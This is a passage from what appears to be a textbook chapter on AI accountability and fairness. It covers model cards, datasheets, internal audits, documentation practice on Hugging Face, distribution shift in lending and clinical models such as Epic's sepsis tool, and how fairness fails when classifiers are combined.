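Gerchick and colleagues would require each report to give the tool's version number, the date the employer first used it, the period the data cover, and the gap at every cut-off instead of only at the median. They would also have employers file every audit with the city and keep the old ones online. Some employers had posted each new report at the same web address as the last one, which erased the only public record of the tool's performance the year before.

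## Documenting a model and who answers for it

An audit report with no version number leaves readers unsure which model the auditor tested, and usually only the developer can tell them. Since 2018 the field has asked developers to publish such facts with the model in a standard form. Others can then hold a developer to what it wrote about the model's purpose and performance.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release each trained model with a document of one or two pages, called a model card. It has nine sections. A card for the lender's model, with invented figures, might look like this:

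| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, March 2026. Average of 500 flow-charts. Questions to the credit-risk team |
| Intended use | Helps this lender's staff decide on personal loans of up to $20,000. Out of scope: mortgages, setting interest rates, screening tenants |
| Factors | Relevant: group, sex, age. Tested: group and sex |
| Metrics | Share of borrowers who repaid but score below the 0.8 threshold |
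| Evaluation data | 10,000 personal loans from 2024, of which borrowers repaid 8,200 |
| Training data | 50,000 personal loans from 2018 to 2023 |
| Quantitative analyses | Everyone 9%, group B 8%, group A 13%, women in group A 18% (95% interval 13% to 23%) |
| Ethical considerations | Postcode is a proxy for group |
| Caveats and recommendations | No outcomes for people the lender refused. Repeat the tests if the threshold changes |

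The model details in a model card tie its results to one version of the model. Mitchell and colleagues show why this matters using Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly, and its fifth did much better, so a card for one would mislead users of the other.

The factors section has separate entries for what might affect performance and what the developer tested. A reader of the lender's card can see that age might affect performance and that the developer hasn't tested for it. Factors can also include equipment and surroundings, such as the camera and lighting for a face detector.

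The quantitative analyses should cover combinations of groups, because the error rate here is 9% overall but twice that for women in group A. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

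All these error rates apply only to the intended use. Suppose a landlord buys the lender's scores to screen tenants. The lender tested the scores against loan repayment, but people short of money may pay their rent first, so the landlord can learn nothing about tenants from the 18%. It is also of little use for setting interest rates, because the test checked only whether each borrower was above or below 0.8.

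Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope entry on warning labels for food and toys. Their card for a smile detector lists emotion detection as out of scope, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only how a face looked. Such an entry also affects who is to blame, because it makes it hard for a landlord who ignores the lender's warning to plead ignorance, or for a lender that sells scores to landlords to claim that it never foresaw the problem.

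Developers may define the intended use as broadly or narrowly as they like. If a lender wrote "any credit decision" but tested the model only on personal loans, a reader could spot the mismatch by comparing the stated use with the evaluation data.

### Datasheets for datasets

A model card gives little detail about how the developer obtained the data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a separate document for that, the datasheet, named after the sheets that come with electronic components. Its questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should use it for, how the creators distribute it and who maintains it.

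One question is whether the data are a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether the sample is representative. The lender would have to answer that its records cover only people whose loans it approved, who probably had better finances than other applicants. For the same reason, the 18% figure on the model card leaves out everyone the lender's earlier rules turned away, including those who would have repaid.

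Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all of a datasheet's questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They tried early drafts on product teams at two large American technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section. They deleted the section and spread its questions among the other sections. They also oppose automating datasheets, because the main benefit for creators is having to think about the answers.

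*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write model cards. Its instructions for the ethics section, like those of Mitchell and colleagues, say that if risks are unknown, the card should note that they were considered. A language model can write this even if nobody considered them.

### The internal audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed a process in which a company's own audit team gathers these documents and tests a system before launch. Unlike most outside auditors, this team can see the training data and unfinished versions of the model. The process has five stages:

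| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Product team: product requirements and a statement of the company's principles. Auditors: ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is involved and interview them | Map of the people involved, interview findings, first analysis of possible failures |
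| Artifact collection | Gather the records of development | Product team: model cards and datasheets. Auditors: checklist of required documents |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Auditors: test results and a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Both teams: plan for fixing problems. Auditors: final report |

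At the lender, the first analysis of failures might include the possibility that using postcodes lowers the scores of creditworthy people in group A. The auditors would then test how often this happens, and the final plan would include a decision on whether to drop the postcode.

Raji and colleagues work through two hypothetical projects. The first, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, could go ahead after retraining on more varied faces. The second is a screening tool for child abuse, which the company might cancel because a missed case could leave a child in danger and a false alarm could break up a family.

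The framework assigns documents to the auditors, the product team or both, but does not require anyone to sign them. It also does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A company that adopts it should probably have one named executive sign the plan for fixing problems, because otherwise each team can assume the other has accepted the remaining risk.

Internal auditors work for the company they audit and judge it by its own principles. Raji and colleagues warn that such audits could turn into reputation management. They point out that internal audits have controlled risk well in aviation and finance, but as part of a system that also requires other checks.

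### Accountability beyond disclosure

Raji and colleagues define accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. This requires that someone has a duty to answer, that someone else has the right to ask, and that a bad answer has consequences. Publishing a document is not enough to meet these requirements.

Suppose the lender publishes its 18% error rate for women in group A. If the card names only "the credit-risk team", no particular person has to explain the figure. If neither applicants nor a regulator has a right to an explanation, the lender can ignore their requests for one. If a regulator can ask questions but cannot fine the lender or make it change the model, the lender can explain the figure and keep using the model unchanged. New York's hiring law has this last weakness, since it sets no minimum impact ratio.

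### What developers write down

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and can post a card with each one. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models that were there on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

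| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly describe how they built a model and leave out how well it works and where it fails. In model cards, only 8.1% of sections on uses discussed misuse or out-of-scope uses. Evaluation sections tended to give results for the whole test set, without separate figures for groups. A keyword search can miss a limitation that a developer mentions under another heading, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

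*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found better documentation in a sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses and over 90% covered evaluation metrics, though results from a sample this small depend heavily on which models it includes. Dataset documentation has similar gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators were best at describing uses and worst at describing how they had collected and processed the data.

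Documentation also gets thinner when developers build on each other's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, 67% of which had a card. Many were derived from an earlier "parent" model, often by fine-tuning (training it further for a new purpose). A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate if it refers readers to the parent's, but the parent's test results may not hold for the derived model.

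The licence also changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child model pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models bans sexually explicit uses and requires developers to pass its terms on with any derived model. When a child's licence differs, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition, so someone who reads only the child's page would not learn about the ban.

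Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure for openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action, although some developers may have picked a familiar licence without checking. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found the opposite trend in downloads, where licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing more open ones. Both findings can be correct, because Laufer and colleagues counted every pair equally, while a few popular models can dominate downloads.

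Large companies vary widely in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build. It used 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its main data sources. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

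Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so readers can't tell how far a high test score reflects memorised answers. The Index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its models are fairer than other companies' models.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It has fallen since then partly because the team changed the indicators and raised the standard for several, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power used for training, which it had published the year before.

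### Whether documentation changes behaviour

The main argument for documentation is that a developer has to test the model to fill in some fields. To report an error rate for women in group A, the lender has to measure it, and may then fix the model before launch. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Perspective API's developers did improve their model, but only after users had noticed the problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue only that a model card at launch might have revealed it earlier.

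The best evidence is from the 2024 edition of the Index, for which its team asked companies to submit reports. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. Public scoring can therefore change what companies disclose, at least for a while. The Index doesn't test whether it also changes how they build models.

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding model cards increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, in two batches, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The researchers then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, against 2.4% for the controls. For the 16 models in the second batch they rose by 29% (95% interval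 11% to 48%), significantly more than for the controls.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch, but the second batch went up only a week later, so its three weeks included Thanksgiving too. Even the positive result is about users, because the models' developers had written no cards. The result gives developers a reason to post a card, though they might write a flattering one.

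Critics argue that documentation replaces enforcement with paperwork. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and recommend outside audits as well. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of limitations sections contained disclaimers such as "not intended for production", compared with 12% across all cards. These disclaimers warn users but also protect the developer. Developers who replace a restrictive licence with a looser one seem to expect no penalty.

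This is good evidence that voluntary documentation is often empty, but it doesn't show that documents have displaced enforcement. A hobbyist who posts a model on Hugging Face would probably face no inspection with or without a model card. New York's hiring law comes closer to showing this, since employers had to post audits that the city did little to check, but no stricter rules existed before the law.

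Good records can also make enforcement easier. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet may expose its creator to legal risk, which gives companies a reason to leave out what a regulator would want to know. American law deals with this for medical devices by requiring manufacturers to keep a file on how they designed each device, including a risk assessment that they update as they discover new risks.

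Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies now say least about, and think governments should consider requiring it. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the Index, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign. A legal requirement would also need inspectors who can see the lender's test results, because the lender could otherwise publish a card that reports the 9% and leaves out the 18%.

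## The same model in a new place or population

Even a complete and accurate model card describes only the people on whom the developer tested the model. Suppose the lender opens in a second city and uses the same formula and threshold. The model card gives an error rate of 18% for women in group A, but women in that group in the new city may have different jobs, incomes and debts, so their error rate could be 10% or 30%.

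Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of reusing a tool designed for one social context in another, where it may mislead or harm people. They trace it to the value computer science places on code that works anywhere. A programmer can treat predicting loan defaults and predicting reoffending as the same task, binary classification, and use the same software for each. Moving a tool between two courts can also fail, because local concerns about fairness may differ. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, list poor portability among eight limits that they think AI research alone cannot remove.

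Selbst and colleagues also describe a framing trap, the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A vendor might guarantee that its risk tool, at certain thresholds, keeps the racial disparity in treatment below 5%. But judges decide whom to detain, and if they follow the tool only some of the time, the guarantee may not hold. A developer could build one court's habits into the model, but the model would then fit other courts less well.

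Transfer learning is a set of methods for adapting a model to new data. Selbst and colleagues object that it treats a new context only as a shift in features (inputs) and labels (outcomes). In the second city, it could account for lower incomes or more defaults, but not for loan officers who ignore the score or for local disagreement about what is fair. The objection is sound, but shifts in features and labels alone can overturn many findings about a model.

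### How a shift changes the fairness measures

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer built a model on and the data it receives in use. With $X$ for a person's inputs and $Y$ for the outcome, the basic types are:

- Covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. The second city has more applicants on low incomes, but people with the same record are as likely to repay as before.
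- Label shift: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. More people default, but defaulters have the same mix of records as before.
- Concept shift: $P(Y \mid X)$ changes because the relationship itself is different. Ten years in the same job stops being a good sign when the town's main employer is about to close.

A label shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too, but only in a way that one can calculate from the new base rate.

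Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups of 1,000 people, each with a base rate of 50%. Group A's base rate then falls to 10%, while its true and false positive rates stay the same:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 180 | 100 |
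| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 31% | 80% |

Chouldechova's identity shows that a lower base rate must reduce the PPV if the error rates stay fixed. The model still satisfies equalised odds but no longer satisfies predictive parity. An auditor who checked only error rates would find no change, even though more than two-thirds of the flags in group A would now be wrong.

A covariate shift can do the reverse. Suppose the lender's scores are calibrated and take only two values, 0.9 and 0.5, and it approves people who score at least 0.8. In the first city, half of group A's applicants score 0.9. Of every 100, 70 would repay, and the lender refuses 25 of those 70, or 36%. In the second city, only 20 of every 100 score 0.9. The lender refuses 40 of the 58 who would repay, or 69%. In both cities, 90% of approved borrowers repay, so a check of only the approved loans would find no problem.

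Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give general conditions for fairness to carry over. If $S$ is the setting and $A$ the group, the equalised-odds gap stays the same when

$$X \perp S \mid Y, A,$$

which means that people of the same group and outcome have the same mix of inputs in both places. The demographic parity gap stays the same when $X \perp S \mid A$. That condition does not mention outcomes, so demographic parity can survive a concept shift that makes the predictions worthless.

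### Fairness corrections in other states and hospitals

Developers can correct a model for fairness, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off, but the right cut-offs depend on the data. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built new prediction tasks from American census surveys to replace the old Adult Income dataset, with separate data for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. In one test, they trained a model on data from a single state to predict who earned more than $50,000, and adjusted its cut-offs until it predicted high incomes at equal rates across racial groups (demographic parity). When they ran it on the other 49 states, the rates could differ again, by amounts that varied considerably between states, and accuracy could rise or fall.

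Time made less difference. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap stayed almost constant, with or without a correction. Ding and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and did not settle on a reason. Perhaps American incomes changed less over those four years than they differ between states, in which case the result may not hold for a period that includes a recession.

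They also compared one national correction with separate ones for each state. Adjusting the national model's cut-offs reduced the gap from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3, with 79.2% accuracy. Separate state models with their own cut-offs reached 80.2% accuracy and a gap of −0.6 points. The state models were already about a point more accurate before the correction, so their higher accuracy came from training locally. The correction lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in both cases.

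The length of follow-up is also part of the setting. ProPublica counted new arrests within two years. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examined how long defendants went before re-arrest, and found a racial disparity even among people with identical COMPAS scores. A score that is calibrated at two years might therefore be miscalibrated for a court concerned with the next six months.

In medicine, the changes can be large. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service to recognise 26 common skin conditions. On other American cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so a developer could reasonably have called it fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older, their mix of skin conditions differed even after adjusting for age and sex, and the images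 were different too. Several types of shift occurred together, and none of the conditions for fairness to carry over were met.

Their other case involved different wards of one Boston hospital. A model trained on general intensive-care patients predicted who would stay more than three days, and the researchers tested it on patients in cardiac units. Its accuracy varied by about 7 points between age groups in both places, but people aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general wards and better ones in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues then used the general patients to correct the model for equalised odds by age, which cut the accuracy gap among those patients from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same correction widened the gap to 11.4 points and raised the violation of equalised odds from 0.05 to 0.16.

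For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the method of correction and the settings. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. Testing fairness in Boston was therefore informative for about half the combinations, and there was no obvious way to know which ones.

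In one of their examples, a model was trained in California to identify healthy X-rays. There, the rate at which it labeled ill patients as healthy did not differ significantly between women and men. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women. Overall accuracy would have shown only a modest decline.

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports that only 24% of published studies evaluate their algorithms on patients from outside the original group.

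### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic Systems' sepsis model before outsiders had tested it properly. Epic, which supplies health-record software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

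The difference does not isolate the effect of moving the model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores recorded after clinicians had acted. By that definition, the model might also have done badly in the hospitals where Epic developed it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

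Later studies give clearer evidence of differences between settings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The setting also changed within one hospital. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, since the hospital suddenly had many patients with a new disease.

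Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It did better than the first version everywhere, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84, but hospitals still differed widely. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

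| | Michigan | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off score | 14 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 20% |

In the invented example above, a lower base rate made flags less reliable because the error rates stayed fixed. Here the hospital with less sepsis had more reliable alerts, because its false positive rate was much lower. With MetroHealth's false positive rate, about 39% of Michigan's alerts would have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan's patients were more complex and more often developed sepsis late in their stay, when it is harder to predict. The new base rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how a model will perform.

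Performance varied with how common sepsis was, but Wong and colleagues found no major deviation from that trend by age, sex, race or ethnicity. They could not say how the second version would perform without local tuning. In August 2025 more than 100 health organisations were still using the first version.

### The same score in different hands

Two counties can use the same tool on similar defendants and still treat people differently. Suppose the tool flags 20% of the people who would not reoffend in each of two groups. Judges in one county detain everyone it flags, while judges in the other detain everyone it flags in group A but release half of those it flags in group B. An audit of the tool gives the same result in both counties, but in the second, people in group A who would not reoffend are twice as likely to be jailed as those in group B. Chouldechova warned that a tool that is fair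 by one criterion could still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where people used it.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how people respond to a score. They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial, leaving out race and gender as inputs. They then asked 554 online workers to estimate the chance that particular defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date. Everyone read a short profile that included the defendant's race, and some also saw the tool's prediction. For each defendant, the score's influence was

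$$I = \frac{t - c}{r - c},$$

where $r$ is the tool's prediction, $c$ the average estimate of people who did not see it and $t$ the average estimate of people who did. If $c$ is 40%, $r$ is 60% and $t$ is 50%, the influence is 0.5.

When a score suggested a higher risk than participants would have guessed, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the tool did for black defendants. So race affected the final estimates even though the tool did not use it. Participants who saw the predictions were still less accurate than the tool alone, and more confident participants tended to do worse.

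*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* objects to inferring what judges do from experiments like this, in which online workers read a few sentences about a case. That is a good reason not to apply the 25.9% to any courtroom. But Green and Chen summarise studies of real judges, which also show that a score does not determine the decision. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a risk tool before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. Another study found that white judges in Florida gave black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same crime and the same score from the state's sentencing formula.

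The Kentucky study found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities, but the online experiment found that it added racial bias. The effect probably depends on how much weight judges give the score, and judges in Kentucky seem to have given it little.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, also warn that officials who see a risk score may pay more attention to reducing risk and less to other goals. In experiments on pretrial release and lending, participants became more averse to risk, according to the abstract of Chen's NeurIPS talk, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. This matters more in some settings, such as sentencing. Selbst and colleagues point out that sentencing has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and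 that a risk score measures something relevant to only some of them.

### Which explanations still hold

An interpretable model does the same arithmetic everywhere. The scorecard that Rudin printed gives a 20-year-old with no prior arrests one point in any county, but the 50% risk of arrest it assigns to that point depends on the people in its data. If the odds of arrest at every score are half as high in another county, the true risk for that score there is 33%. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first Epic model was a regression with fixed coefficients. It therefore made the same calculation in every hospital, but its accuracy varied widely.

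The justification for using an input may not hold in a new place either. The pneumonia model gave asthma patients a lower risk because the hospitals in its data sent them straight to intensive care. In a hospital with no intensive-care unit, the model's graph for asthma would look the same, but asthma patients would not get the care that had lowered their risk.

Feature attributions can change even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose a linear model with independent inputs adds 0.01 to the score for each $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $50,000. If the average applicant in the first city earns $40,000, the Shapley value for her income is 0.01 × (50 − 40) = +0.10. If the average in the second city is $70,000, the value is −0.20. Both values are correct, because each compares her with a different population. But if the lender told her only the sign, she would think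 that its two branches had opposite rules about income. Using the first city's data as the background in both cities would avoid the change, but it would compare her with people who live somewhere else.

Conditional Shapley values depend even more on the local population, because they also use the correlations between inputs. In the earlier example, group membership had a value of 0.25 because it matched the postcode perfectly. In a city where both groups were spread evenly across postcodes, its value would be 0. Similarly, postcode may be a proxy for race in one city but not in another, so an auditor would have to check again in each new city.

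A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan with $10,000 more income" stays true as long as the formula and threshold stay the same. But the lender may give the same applicant a different counterfactual in the second city, because it measures each change relative to the typical spread there. In the earlier example, the typical spreads were $20,000 for income and $10,000 for debt, and the applicant's nearest change was to earn $10,000 more. If debts in the second city have a typical spread of $20,000, her nearest change is to pay off $6,700 of debt instead, even though she and the model are the same.

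### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to repeat the audit locally. Wong and colleagues recommend this for every hospital that adopts the Epic model, and it works even if no one knows why performance changed. But even a large hospital may have too little data on small groups. MetroHealth contributed 103,818 visits, but only 30 were by Asian patients with sepsis. If the model caught 18 of those 30 cases, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from about 42% to 78%. Pooling data from several hospitals would narrow the interval, but it assumes that the hospitals are alike. A lender repeating an audit also has to wait, perhaps for years, to learn who repays.

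If a developer knew how the data would shift, she could work out in advance which findings would hold. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, taught one way to do this at the FAT* conference. The developer draws a causal diagram of how the data arise, marks the parts likely to differ between places, and builds a model whose predictions do not depend on those parts. For example, she might remove the influence of one hospital's habits in ordering tests. The method needs no data from the new site, which helps because she cannot collect data from every place that might use the model.

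Schrouff and colleagues instead use a small sample from the new site to find out what has shifted. To learn whether Colombian patients really have different skin conditions or are just older, one can weight the two samples so that their ages match and then compare the conditions. Identifying a shift this way works well, but it doesn't necessarily provide a way to correct for it. One existing method keeps only the inputs that meet the conditions for fairness to carry over, but in the intensive-care case it would have left none. The tests can also miss a shift when the sample is small or when nobody recorded the variable responsible, such as the reason for admission. They are therefore more useful as a warning that a finding will not transfer than as evidence that it will.

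Yang and colleagues instead chose, from sufficiently accurate models, those whose internal values contained the least information about a patient's race, sex or age. Across 42 tests on outside data, these models had smaller fairness gaps on average than the models with the smallest gaps on the original data. Choosing models this way requires no outside data, but it is less suitable for diseases in which sex or age has a causal role, because a model without that information could make worse predictions.

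Some shifts happen only after launch, so the user also has to monitor the model. Saria and Subbaswamy suggest checking each new case and rejecting the prediction if the person is unlike anyone in the training data, or if the model was often wrong about similar people. This should prevent some bad errors, but someone must decide the rejected cases another way, and those cases will probably come disproportionately from groups that were rare in the training data. Schrouff and colleagues recommend that hospitals also consider running a model silently before staff act on it. Otherwise monitoring may detect a problem only after it has affected patients, as with the Michigan alerts. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment.

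A court or hospital can also refuse to reuse the model. Selbst and colleagues use the term "solutionism trap" for overlooking that the best answer may involve no technology. They think refusal is most appropriate where people still disagree about what fairness requires or the setting is too complicated to model. Another option is to build a new model for the population concerned. *The Case for Local AI Development* favors this approach for software that looks for tuberculosis and silicosis in X-rays of southern Africa's former miners, arguing that imported systems lose accuracy on people unlike those in their training data.

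Refusing to reuse a model can also do harm, because judges and doctors make biased decisions without one, as Selbst and colleagues acknowledge. A court should therefore compare the imported tool with what its judges already do, including how often each would detain people who would not have reoffended. The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. A small county may have too few cases for this comparison, which would leave it with little evidence that the tool improves on its judges.

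## A model fine-tuned or built into another system

Companies that reuse a model often retrain it first or make it one step in a longer process. An audit of the original model then covers only part of the system whose decision affects the applicant.

Suppose an employer buys two screening tools, one for résumés and one for recorded interviews. Each passes half of group A and half of group B, so each satisfies demographic parity. In group A the tools happen to pass the same people, but in group B their choices are unrelated:

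| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the résumé tool | 50% | 50% |
| Passes the interview tool | 50% | 50% |
| Passes both | 50% | 25% |
| Passes at least one | 50% | 75% |

If the employer shortlists only people who pass both tools, group B gets through half as often as group A. If it shortlists anyone who passes either, group B gets through more often. Neither vendor could find these gaps in its own test results, because they depend on how the two tools' decisions overlap.

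### Fair parts in an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, worked out when fair classifiers add up to a fair system. They mostly used individual fairness, under which two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them for the task. One of their examples is college admission, where what matters to a student is usually getting at least one offer. If college $i$ admits her with probability $p_i$, and the colleges decide independently, her chance of an offer is

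$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

If two students differ by 0.1 in qualifications, a college that admits one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.1 is fair by this standard. But if both students apply to five such colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 points where the standard allows 10. After thirty applications the gap falls to 4 points, because both students are almost sure of a place. Real students apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, where the gap is large. Dwork and Ilvento also found that a fair system stays fair when a fair college is added, if every student already has at least a 50% chance of an offer and the new college also gives everyone at least 50%.

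Group measures have a similar problem. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of approval at any one lender, while half of group A is certain of approval and the other half has a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two lenders and needs one approval, 93.75% of group B succeeds, compared with 87.5% of group A. If they need both approvals, 56.25% of group B succeeds, compared with 62.5% of group A.

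Dwork and Ilvento regard the first of these gaps as something of a technicality. The second application brought people's chances closer together, and the lenders could have avoided the gap only by ignoring real differences within group A. So a gap in the combined system isn't always evidence of unfair treatment either, and an auditor has to decide which outcome matters before measuring anything.

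Classifiers with different tasks can also interfere with each other. For example, on a web page with space for one advert, a recruiter might bid for two equally qualified people with probability 0.8 each, which is fair. A household-goods firm bids for the first person with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1, and outbids the recruiter whenever it bids. The first person then sees the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any rule the platform uses to choose between bids, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce this kind of unfairness.

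As a remedy, they propose that the platform pick an advertiser at random before anyone looks at the person. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each person sees the job advert with probability 0.40. However, fewer people see any advert, and the second person's chance of seeing one falls from 82% to 45%.

A recruiter who notices the imbalance might bid more for women, but this can make things worse in a way that the usual test misses. Suppose the household-goods firm mainly wants to reach new mothers, who make up 50 of the 100 qualified women. The recruiter reaches 60 of 100 qualified men and raises its bids for women until it reaches 60 of the 100 women too. Those 60 women might include all 50 who aren't new mothers and only 10 who are. The recruiter then satisfies parity between men and women, and it may have no data on who is a parent, or no legal right to collect any.

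Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the components alone cannot show whether the system is fair, since parts that look unfair can also combine into a fair system.

Recent experiments with language models point the same way, though less firmly than their authors suggest. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, built 20 systems in which three language models discuss a person's record and agree on a prediction, using the Adult Income and German Credit data. For three of the systems, the gap in accuracy between men and women on Adult Income was:

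| | Each model alone | After discussion, in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| System 2 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| System 3 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

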